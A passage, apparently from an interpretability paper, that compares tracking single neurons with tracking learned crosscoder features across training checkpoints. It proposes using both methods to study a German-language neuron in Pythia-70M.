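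| Effect of leaving out a checkpoint | Scores at other checkpoints stay the same | Features at other checkpoints can change |
| Feature spread over many neurons | Hard to see in any one neuron | Can appear as one feature |
| Likely error | Mistaking a change of neurons for a change in what the model represents | Mistaking a change in the dictionary for a change in the model |

Following a learned feature can't show when an interpretable neuron formed, because the feature may never align with a single neuron. Xu et al. and Bayazit et al. followed features of the residual stream, and He et al. followed features of the unembedding. Neither the residual stream nor the unembedding contains MLP neurons.

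The two methods would be most useful together. For example, researchers could fit a crosscoder to the activations of the layer containing neuron 669, the lasting German neuron in Pythia-70M. This could show whether a single German feature existed throughout and gradually became concentrated on that neuron, or whether the short-lived German neurons represented something else, such as common German tokens. Researchers would have to fit the crosscoder both with and without the checkpoints near step 0, and trust only a history that appeared in both fits.
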